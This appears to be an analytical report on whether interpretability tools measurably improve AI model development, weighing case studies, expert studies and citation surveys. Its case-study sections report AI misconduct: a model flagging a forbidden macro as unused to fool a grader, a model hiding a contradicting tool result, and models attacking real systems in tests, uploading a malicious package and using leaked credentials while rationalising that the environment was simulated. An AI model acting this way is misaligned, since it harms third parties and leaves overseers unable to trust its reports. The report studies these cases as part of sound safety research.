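# Do interpretability tools improve model development? The evidence beyond case studies

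## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to improve model development?

An interpretability tool is a method for explaining why an AI model behaves as it does. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. When the model reads a prompt, each layer computes further lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer turns these into a prediction of the next word. People can't read the weights as rules, so interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers do. White-box methods read or change the model's weights, activations, or gradients, which measure how the output would change if one of the numbers changed slightly. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

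People want such explanations for many reasons, including scientific curiosity and legal duties. This report examines a practical one, the toolmakers' claim that developers who use their tools will find faults, trace causes and end up with better models. Even sympathetic researchers think this claim still needs to be demonstrated. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, and they concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives.

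### The development loop

Developers choose training data and an architecture (the layout of the network), train the model, evaluate it, diagnose what went wrong, change something, and check whether the change helped. They repeat this cycle mostly on small models, because training a large one is expensive.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such loop in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of fully open models from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI. Training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and, by the team's account, cost $2.75 million. The team did much of its thinking earlier, in trials that used far less compute. To judge a candidate dataset, it typically took 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of it, added 5 billion tokens of web text, continued training a model on the mixture, and compared the result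 with a model given 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, the team tested 25 data sources in 80 of these "microanneals". Promising sources then went into full trial mixes of 100 billion tokens, in five rounds. Later, when the team did not know the best learning rate for a stage, it ran four in parallel.

All of this is trial and error with careful record-keeping. It produces strong models without looking inside the network, so it is the baseline an interpretability tool has to improve on.

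An interpretability tool could be used at any step of model development. When developers choose data, it could show what a dataset would teach a model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examine preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better, and look for concepts that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Nobody meant to reward some of those concepts. On Dolci, the Olmo project's preference data, this led them to find that models trained on it became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Interpretability can also inform architecture, though more slowly. Orgad and colleagues trace part of the design of Mamba, an alternative to the standard transformer network, to the earlier discovery of the circuits that let transformers pick up patterns from a prompt. *Scaling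 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and builds interpretability constraints into every stage of training.

*LensLapse* (2026), which presents a web application for stepping through a model's saved checkpoints, observes that interpretability tools almost always analyse finished models, although the phenomena they reveal emerge during training. A tool can also alter the training signal. To ensure that a model gains nothing by showing an unwanted trait, Bhalla and colleagues train it on $r - \lambda s$, where $r$ is the reward for an answer, $s$ is a tool's score for how strongly the answer shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

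During evaluation, a white-box tool might reveal that a model scored well for the wrong reason, for instance that its activations mark the prompt as a test. Diagnosis is the most obvious use for these tools, and the practitioners whom Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* asked for help finding root causes. Several of them added that once a model is in use, the fault may be in the surrounding software, where studying the model won't find it. Developers can act on a tool's output by removing training examples, editing weights or shifting activations. They can then use the tool to check whether the suspected mechanism has gone, but if they chose the fix with the same tool, they should also measure the behaviour separately.

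### The main families of tools

Feature attributions score how important each part of an input is to one output. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for language models, assigns these scores to tokens or longer spans of text. A saliency map shows them as a heat map over the pixels of an image. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses game theory to estimate how much adding a given feature to the others changes a prediction, on average. The scores are easy to read but can be unstable. One practitioner told Hong and colleagues that LIME, a related method, was "highly volatile, depending on the seed", and trusted SHAP only somewhat more.

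Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this as requiring too much compute even for small models. Most methods therefore approximate the result. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) identifies influence functions as the basis of most modern methods. These estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. They compare the gradient for that example with the gradient for the output in question, after correcting for the curvature of the loss (the quantity that training minimises). The estimates are hard to check because retraining takes so much compute. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers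 also resort to testing whether the scores help with a later task, such as picking good training data.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. For example, a developer might train a probe on activations from true and false sentences to tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without such labels, that breaks each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts that trigger it. Circuit tracing estimates how far each feature pushed the model towards a particular output and connects the features in a graph.

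Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) build one steering direction by subtracting a model's activations on dishonest responses from its activations on honest ones, then add that direction to the activations while the model runs. If the behaviour shifts as expected, the developer has some evidence of what the direction represents, and perhaps a rough fix.

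The two newest families of tools produce ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder positions, then ask, for example, whether the sentiment is positive. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

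A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. One model turns the activation into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train both models to minimize the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Their NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. The training objective doesn't directly reward truth, and the texts often get the theme right but invent details, such as a named king who appears nowhere in the passage.

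### Four claims that are easy to run together

When someone reports that a tool "helps", they may mean any of these:

1. The tool's output is accurate.
2. A person, or an AI agent doing the work, learns something from it.
3. A better decision follows.
4. The finished model is better than it would otherwise have been.

Medicine has had to separate similar claims about diagnostic tests. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 100 commercial products, sorts its evidence with a six-level scheme that Fryback and Thornbury devised in 1991. The lowest level covers whether a technique does what it is supposed to do, and the highest covers its costs and benefits to society. The levels matter because evidence tends to be concentrated at the lower ones. Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that health systems often adopt tests for infectious diseases based on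 accuracy alone, although the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with the results.

An invented example shows how some of the claims can be true of an AI model while others are false. A company's chatbot answers about one English prompt in 500 in Portuguese. The cause is a batch of bad training pairs in which somebody translated the prompts into English but left the replies in Portuguese. From these pairs, the model has learned to respond to faint hints that a user writing in English is a native Portuguese speaker. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a real fault of a similar kind.

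Suppose a developer runs an NLA on the activations just before one of the stray replies, and the text accurately mentions a Portuguese-speaking user. She may still learn nothing from it, because she already knew from the transcript that the model was about to write Portuguese and so must represent Portuguese internally. Or she may overlook the useful sentence among hundreds of others, half of them wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the version of this problem that affects AI agents, where a tool can bring up accurate evidence but the agent underuses it, fails to separate it from noise, or never turns it into a hypothesis.

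Suppose she does learn something new about the mechanism, namely that the mention of Portuguese appears early in the prompt, long before any reply. If she then adds a few thousand English conversations to the training data, as she would have done after reading the transcripts, her better understanding hasn't improved her decision. It could even make her decision worse. If she becomes convinced that the guess about nationality is the whole fault, she might suppress it by steering and leave the bad pairs where they are.

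Suppose instead that she makes the better decision. She reasons that such a persistent guess must come from the data, so she searches for mismatched pairs and deletes them. The finished model may still be no better. The next version might have used a new dataset without those pairs anyway. Deleting them might also remove most of the Portuguese from the training data, so that the chatbot serves its actual Portuguese users badly. Or the search might take two weeks, leaving a more serious fault unfixed at release.

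The later claims don't strictly depend on the earlier ones, either. An NLA text with false details could still lead a developer to the relevant part of the dataset and so help her improve the model. Accuracy is worth measuring because it makes such improvements more likely, but measuring it is no substitute for measuring whether the model improved.

### Uplift over unaided practice

In the phrase "than it would otherwise have been", "otherwise" means that the developer in the example works on the same fault without the tool under test. She has the same time and budget, and can use every other method she normally would, such as reading transcripts, varying the prompts, searching the data, or retraining a small model to test a hunch. This is called unaided practice. Uplift is the difference in a measured outcome between work done with the tool and unaided practice. The outcome might be the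 hours it took to find the cause, or the share of replies in the wrong language, provided that somebody also checks the model's other abilities.

By this standard, the NLA could work as its makers hope and still show no uplift, because a ten-line script that detects the language of each prompt and reply would find the bad pairs in an afternoon. Claeys and colleagues describe a medical equivalent, a study in which a new test fails to reduce antibiotic use because the doctors were already avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. So uplift depends on both the tool and the quality of ordinary practice, and it can shrink as that practice improves.

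For a set of $n$ development problems, the average uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{\text{tool}} - Y_i^{\text{unaided}}\right),$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome on problem $i$, scored so that higher is better. A developer who has already solved a problem with the tool can't go back and solve it fresh without it, so no one observes both terms for the same person and the same problem. Estimating the missing term is the job of a controlled trial. A case study usually supplies only the first.

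An evaluation should count the tool's cost, most simply by deducting it from the shared budget. Some tools require little computing. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 GPU-hours, which costs $20 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. By comparison, one Olmo-style microanneal on a 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly 360 GPU-hours, or about $720, at the training speed Ettinger and colleagues report. NLAs cost more than the oracle. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and that reading a single activation requires generating hundreds of tokens, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript. For the cheaper tools, the developer's time, including days spent on false leads, is probably a larger expense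 than computing.

An average effect can also hide variation between cases. In a trial that Claeys and colleagues discuss, rapid tests for respiratory viruses cut antibiotic prescribing in emergency departments by about 10% overall, yet some centres saw no change and others prescribed more, all under the same protocol. An interpretability tool could likewise rescue one project and waste a week on each of the next five. One success establishes that a tool can help. The much stronger general claim is that giving developers interpretability tools improves results over unaided practice, on average, across many development problems, after accounting for the time and resources the tools require.

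## What do case studies of interpretability in model development show?

Much of the case for interpretability tools rests on accounts of individual faults that researchers used the tools to explain. Some of the most detailed come from Anthropic. In their paper on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe odd behaviour they investigated while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and one example from the audit of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. They built the tool and chose the cases, mainly to show readers what NLA texts are like. But the cases are worth examining closely because they also looked for supporting evidence using other methods.

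### English prompts, Russian replies

The invented story of the Portuguese replies is a simplified version of what happened with Opus 4.6. Early checkpoints sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt about self-harm that mentioned vodka.

The word "vodka" in the prompt doesn't seem to have triggered the Russian reply. The researchers ran an NLA over the prompt and found texts about Russian at positions before that word, which "vodka" can't have caused because a language model reads from left to right. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

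Next, the researchers searched the NLA texts for language names in five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the NLA texts persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply well before the model began writing in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, which indicates that the NLA wasn't naming languages at random.

The researchers suspected that the model had learned to fixate on a user's "real" native language during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example prompts and replies. They thought the data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies, as in the Portuguese story, and they later found training data of this kind.

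The pairs probably caused the switching, but this hasn't been established, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report deleting the pairs and retraining. They also don't say what Anthropic changed, or whether anyone had looked for the cause without the NLA.

That last omission matters because ordinary methods might well have worked. Swapping "vodka" for "champagne" requires no access to activations. Someone who had read five transcripts in which the model answered English prompts in another language might have gone straight to the fine-tuning data to look for similar examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the NLA was special, but they compare it with other interpretability tools. They find it hard to imagine what they could have asked a tool like an activation oracle to arrive at the same observation. That is a fair point in favour of NLAs over oracles, but it is not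 evidence about whether NLAs work better than a language detector.

### The wrong answer from the calculator

Anthropic's automated behavioural tests had found another fault in Opus 4.6. When a software tool returned a surprising result, the model sometimes ignored it and didn't tell the user. In the published example, the user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Its answer was right, but the same habit could hide a failed software test.

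The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the sum in advance and copied its own answer, rather than setting out to deceive the user about what the code returned. They showed the model calculating 491 beforehand and returning to that number later. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

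They checked this account with attribution graphs, the output of circuit tracing. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem. Both the model's own answer and the returned 492 influenced the final reply, but the model's own answer did so more strongly. Attribution graphs don't produce prose, so they avoid the risk of fabricated sentences that comes with an NLA, and they are good support for the claim that the model had its answer ready. The claim about deception lacks this support and depends on where certain words appeared in the NLA texts.

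The remedy could depend on which explanation is correct. A developer who suspects deception might add honesty training, while one who suspects copying might add examples in which the software contradicts the model's expectations. The paper describes no remedy and no attempt to distinguish the explanations by the model's behavior alone. One such test would repeat the experiment with sums too hard for the model to solve without the software. If copying is the cause, most of the misreporting should disappear, because the model would have no answer of its own to copy.

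Researchers sometimes have a hypothesis before they use an interpretability tool. Opus 4.6 would repeatedly give a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own working kept producing the right one, 24. The researchers named this behaviour "answer thrashing". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate it, but they say they already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers attached. If they hadn't said so, the case would look like another in which the idea came from the NLA.

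### A variable called No_macro_used

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros, which are named shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway, and near the top of its script it set a variable, No_macro_used, to "True". The model did not explain why in anything it wrote. The NLA texts described the variable as a trick to mislead a presumed grader.

Anyone who read the script could see that the variable was false. The NLA suggested a motive, which is harder to check. The researchers looked for support by giving an artificial problem to a different model, Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but the background instructions included a line of code that gave a small reward for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line and almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, but the NLA texts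 did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether what the NLA texts described affected the model's answer. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token of the prompt. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector instead. The edit didn't explicitly mention odd numbers, so it is hard to explain this result as the tool simply inserting an answer.

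The experiment makes it more believable that NLAs can detect unspoken reasoning about rewards, but it can't confirm that Mythos Preview was trying to fool a grader on that occasion. The experiment was also fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think-tank commentary, relays Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model is "greatly improved". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't link any improvement to the NLA reading, and they don't compare that reading with the judgement of someone who saw only the transcript. System cards (the safety reports published with new models) also tend to lack this comparison.

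### The cybersecurity incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident. Each model's task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

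At first, Anthropic largely accepted that reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew this reading in its September assessment and now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

White-box tools seem ideal for testing whether a model believes what it writes, because they don't rely on the model's own account. Anthropic used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the T-lens picked up words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA texts indicated that something was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation.

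Anthropic doesn't report how often NLA texts describe things as real when the environment is simulated, and the 19% can't be interpreted without that control figure. One text described a cryptocurrency wallet as "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated", which could reflect a hidden belief about the internet or just a convincing web page.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about whether it was doing harm. In 2,430 answers, the model said its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. For 103 of these answers (4%), the NLA texts showed repeated signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic points out, the model was writing a justification in those answers, so the NLA may only have been describing what the model wrote.

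An internal research model involved in another incident produced a similar pattern. Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers the model said no and then carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed the rationalisation signal. Answers in which the model stopped showed no reliable signal, but the value of this comparison depends on how many such answers there were. If they were the 15 remaining answers to the same question, there would be about an even chance of seeing no signal in any of them, even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

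Anthropic says the white-box findings on Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Experiments on inputs and outputs produced more striking evidence. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of software output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this in about 1% of its actions.

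The researchers also edited the transcript at chosen points and ran the model again from there, a method called resampling. Adding evidence of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. So the model could recognise the evidence, but doubt alone wasn't enough to stop it. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet reduced uploads by the original route to zero.

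Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less certain about resampling and interpretability. But the resampling results show what the model did under changed conditions, which is easier to interpret than a 3-point difference in words of doubt.

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Its best lead, which came from its own training records, was that it had left some alignment environments out of the training of the released Mythos 5. These tasks teach a model to respect limits, for instance by making a job impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint from the middle of training, using a broader set of these environments. On a scale of biased reasoning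 from 1 (best) to 10, the resulting model had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 6 for the checkpoint both were trained from.

Here a change to training was followed by a measured change in behaviour. The language-switching case lacks this kind of evidence, and getting it didn't require an interpretability tool. The NLAs and the T-lens added weak evidence about the model's state of mind, but Anthropic doesn't credit them with finding a cause or choosing a remedy. The question was harder than with Opus 4.6, though, because no training data could confirm what Mythos 5 believed.

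A separate incident came closer to having two parallel investigations. In July 2026, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic analysed the incident independently of the institute.

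*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for the institute, describes rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation and questioning the model. Neither method requires access to activations. The investigation found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

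This is close to what Anthropic, which had access to NLAs, had concluded about the PyPI incident, which suggests that an outside team can reach similar conclusions without them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two incidents differed and the institute's team could have read Anthropic's September assessment before finishing its own.

### Ten successes out of how many?

The language-switching case shows that people who read NLA texts can make a specific and apparently correct guess about a leading model's training data. A case study can reveal a mechanism, as the arithmetic example did once the attribution graphs agreed with the NLA. It can also suggest a hypothesis to test properly.

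Case studies of successes can't show how often an interpretability tool works, because the same cases could be published whether failures were rare or common. Suppose an AI company publishes ten cases in which a tool led its staff to the cause of a fault. If they had tried the tool on 12 faults, it worked 83% of the time, and any developer with a puzzling fault should consider it. If they had tried it on 400, it worked 2.5% of the time. At two working days per attempt, each success took 2.4 days of work in the first scenario and 80 days in the second.

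Readers rarely learn which scenario applies, because researchers have little reason to write up an afternoon spent reading NLA texts that led nowhere. Often there isn't even a clear failure to report, because someone just reads the output, doesn't find it useful and tries something else.

Investigators also select evidence within a case. NLAs take too much compute to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators must choose where to look. Each reading contains several claims, many of them false, and once investigators know the cause, they can easily go back and find a sentence that fits. To guard against this, the researchers give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which they found were more likely to be true. The search for language names across whole transcripts applied the same idea more strictly, which is one reason that case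 is more convincing than the macro case.

Even if we knew the true success rate, we wouldn't know the uplift, meaning how much better staff did with the tool than they would have done without it. Suppose that in the first scenario, colleagues with a search box and a short script would have found nine of the same ten causes in the same two days. The tool would then have added only one diagnosis in 12 attempts. In the second scenario, suppose staff used the tool only on faults that everyone had failed to solve for a month. If nobody would have solved those faults without it, all ten successes are gains, and the tool with the 2.5% success rate may be the more valuable one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a comparison of this sort with auditing agents, but on a planted flaw rather than on faults like these.

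Developers could make their case studies much more informative, most easily by recording a prediction in advance. In the language-switching case, before opening the fine-tuning data, a researcher could have recorded the prediction that it would contain English prompts with replies in the five languages the model had switched to, and few with replies in languages it had never switched to.

Some more invented numbers show why the second half of that prediction is useful. Suppose a search would find some mismatched pairs 95% of the time if they were the cause, but also 30% of the time if they weren't, because large multilingual datasets are messy. Finding them multiplies the odds that they are the cause by about 3. If the languages would match as predicted 90% of the time when the pairs are the cause, but only 3% of the time otherwise, finding the match multiplies the odds by 30. And because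 the researcher wrote the prediction down first, we know she didn't fit her explanation to what she found.

A log of every attempt to diagnose a fault with an interpretability tool would show how often the tools help, which case studies leave out. Before seeing any output, developers would record the fault, the time they planned to spend and what they had already tried. They would add the result afterwards, even if it was "nothing useful". Anthropic's September assessment partly does this by reporting weak results along with the rest. For example, white-box analysis of the internal research model's reasoning during the incident found no sign of a hidden belief that its environment was real, apart from one point where the model seemed to be rationalising.

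The most informative addition would be a second team working without the tool. Both teams would get the same transcripts, access to training data and deadline, but only one would get the NLA, and they wouldn't talk until both had written down a diagnosis. If the team without the NLA found the mismatched pairs first, the case would no longer count in the tool's favour, however accurate the NLA texts were. A single comparison might only show which team had the better researchers, so the company would have to repeat it over many faults, with the teams taking turns to use the tool, before attributing the difference to the tool.

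## How much can expert opinion, hypothetical scenarios and company adoption tell us?

Having two separate teams work on every fault would be slow and expensive, so people who argue for interpretability tools often rely on evidence that is easier to gather. They show a tool to experts and ask what they think, describe how a developer might use it, or point out that other researchers cite the work and companies pay for it. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't measure uplift directly.

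### Asking experts

Expert studies are most revealing when the researchers also check how well the experts did. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a visual interface that helps people check the descriptions of SAE features. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the descriptions and another score them. With DECODE, the user sorts some of the features by hand into five categories, including "well explained" and "noisy activation" (the texts that activate the feature have nothing in common), and a small classifier learns from those labels to sort the rest.

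Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using DECODE to sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand. Their comments were mostly favourable. One had done this kind of work in spreadsheets and said a tool like DECODE would have been "much more convenient". All three praised a chart that showed how often the classifier's predictions flipped as they added labels.

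Their results were less impressive. One of the paper's authors spent about eight hours labelling 233 of the features, with help from a language model, to provide an answer key. Macro-F1 measures how well the experts found the features in each category without mislabelling others, and a perfect score is 1. The three experts scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, while a set of fixed thresholds, applied without human judgement, scored 0.36.

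The problem was mostly the classifier. The experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. So the chart that all three experts liked reassured them about the weakest part of the process. It showed that the predictions were becoming stable, which can happen whether or not they are right. However, DECODE deliberately sends ambiguous features to the experts, so the 233 test features were probably harder than average.

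When Kim and colleagues pooled the work of all three experts, the score rose to 0.62. But the test contained only features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so pooling replaced every classifier label in the test with a human one. The pooled score is therefore little evidence of label quality for the other 16,151 features, which still depend on the classifiers.

The overall score also doesn't show a trade-off between the two methods. The experts caught 67% to 87% of the noisy features and the thresholds caught only 10%, but the thresholds were better at identifying good descriptions. A developer who mainly wants to avoid relying on meaningless features might reasonably prefer the experts' labels. To estimate uplift, though, we would need to know how well the same three people could have done in two hours with a spreadsheet, which nobody tested.

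In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they used SemanticLens, a web tool for investigating vision models. The participants examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each prediction, SemanticLens lists the SAE features that contributed most, each with a slider that can switch the feature off or double its strength. The user then sees the new prediction. In one task, text written over images misled CLIP, so that it failed to recognise a banana, for example. In the other, swapping a man for a woman shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job.

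All eight participants corrected both faults and spoke well of steering. One fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong or which feature was responsible. Only one participant understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model.

Labarta and colleagues interpret their results cautiously. Everyone succeeded, so the tasks could not show whether one tool works better than another. Participants always studied the list of features before they got the sliders, so any change in their reasoning could have come from practice. The average number of attempts fell from 2.1 on the first task to 1.5 on the second, which probably reflects learning too. One participant doubted that steering would add much in such obvious cases and wanted a task they couldn't solve on their own, in effect asking for a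 comparison with unaided practice.

Correcting CLIP's prediction for one image also doesn't necessarily improve the model overall. Suppressing a feature for "woman" might fix a prediction about one doctor but spoil many others. Three participants worried about such side effects, and one suggested a global score so that users could weigh a fix against the damage it does elsewhere.

Practitioners misunderstood earlier tools as well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and generalised additive models (which are simple enough to plot one input at a time) and surveyed 197 data scientists. They found that people trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The methods have changed a great deal since then, but the eight SemanticLens interviews give little reason to think that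 users now understand their tools before trusting them.

Developers' satisfaction and confidence are poor measures of whether a tool improves their work. People can easily tell whether a tool is quick and pleasant, but they often can't tell whether it led them to the right diagnosis, and they never see how they would have done without it. Those who volunteer to test an interpretability tool probably like interpretability already, and they may be giving their opinion to the people who built the tool. Suppose a tool raises developers' confidence in their diagnoses from 60% to 80%, while the share of correct diagnoses stays at 60%. The tool would do well in a satisfaction survey but make their work worse, because developers who are 80% sure will skip checks they would have run at 60%.

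Expert sessions are much better at finding faults in the tool itself. One DECODE user read the machine-written descriptions before looking at the texts behind them, and later had to reverse three labels. The other two read the texts first and avoided the problem. Kim and colleagues concluded that an interface should make users look at the raw evidence first. Sessions with three people suggested this improvement, but that is far too few people to estimate how much the tool helps.

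### Imagining how a developer would use the tool

A hypothetical scenario takes even less effort, since it needs no participants. We can walk step by step through the investigation of the developer whose chatbot answers some English prompts in Portuguese, and check whether an NLA would fit into her work at all. She needs access to the model's activations, which she won't have if she is customising another company's model over the internet. She has to choose which tokens to read. Once she suspects the training data, she needs permission to see it and some way to search it. After deleting the bad pairs, she has to check that the chatbot still works for people who write in Portuguese.

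An exercise like this can show that a proposal is incoherent, for instance because one step requires information that no earlier step produces. It can also reveal a missing step or a developer need that the toolmakers overlooked. Real users can then point out further gaps. One DECODE expert, for example, wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would activate, but the screen showed only fixed examples.

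The scenario can't measure the tool's effect, because its author decides what happens. The developer might notice the useful clue or miss it, and either story would be coherent. The author also chooses the fault, and will tend to choose one that suits the tool.

Putting numbers on the steps doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the tool improves the model only if its output contains the clue, the developer notices the clue, she makes a better decision because of it, and the resulting fix works. If we guess that each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the tool helps in 66% of cases, but if we guess 60%, it helps in only 13%. Neither guess is absurd, and we can't tell from the scenario which is closer to the truth. The scenario is still useful because it identifies four probabilities that an experiment could measure.

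It is even harder to imagine fairly what would have happened without the tool. Someone who already knows that an NLA revealed the cause will struggle to think of all the other ways a colleague might have found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on this kind of scenario when they doubted that an activation oracle could have matched their NLA. Someone who had more experience with oracles, or who simply didn't know the answer, might have thought of the right question to ask one.

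### Citations and surveyed opinion

Influence on other researchers can at least be observed. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

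The survey answers were favourable. Even among respondents from outside the field, 60% said that interpretability and analysis gave them research ideas, and only nine of the 138 said that it didn't affect their work. Most agreed that without it, progress over the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. Oddly, those who worked in the field, or who read more of it than of other topics, rated its effect on progress lower than everyone else did.

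Mosbach and colleagues asked how important interpretability is for five kinds of research. Respondents rated it least important for engineering large language models, the area closest to model development, and 31% said it was not important there. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher, so the survey mostly measures researchers' beliefs about engineering. The respondents also answered in spring 2024, before NLAs and activation oracles existed.

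None of this evidence shows how often interpretability has changed how people build models. The closest figures come from a citation study by Mosbach and colleagues, who looked at papers that the search engine Semantic Scholar classed as drawing heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those from outside the field proposed new methods. This is good evidence that interpretability findings reach people who build things. But that share isn't a success rate, because the sample excluded every new method developed without drawing on interpretability.

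Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability research, many of which introduced popular models, methods and datasets. Of these, 22 drew heavily on at least some interpretability work, and the other 28 did not. They conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

Both figures may overstate the influence of white-box tools, because the study's category covers nearly any research that aims to understand language models. It includes datasets that test models for stereotypes, which many later papers on reducing bias cite. Those datasets examine a model's outputs, so their influence isn't evidence that looking inside a model helps.

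One respondent raised the more basic objection that the survey asked whether interpretability was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time. Researchers could build hundreds of methods on an interpretability finding and still might have done better by spending those years on data quality. Citation counts don't measure what that alternative would have achieved.

### What companies pay for

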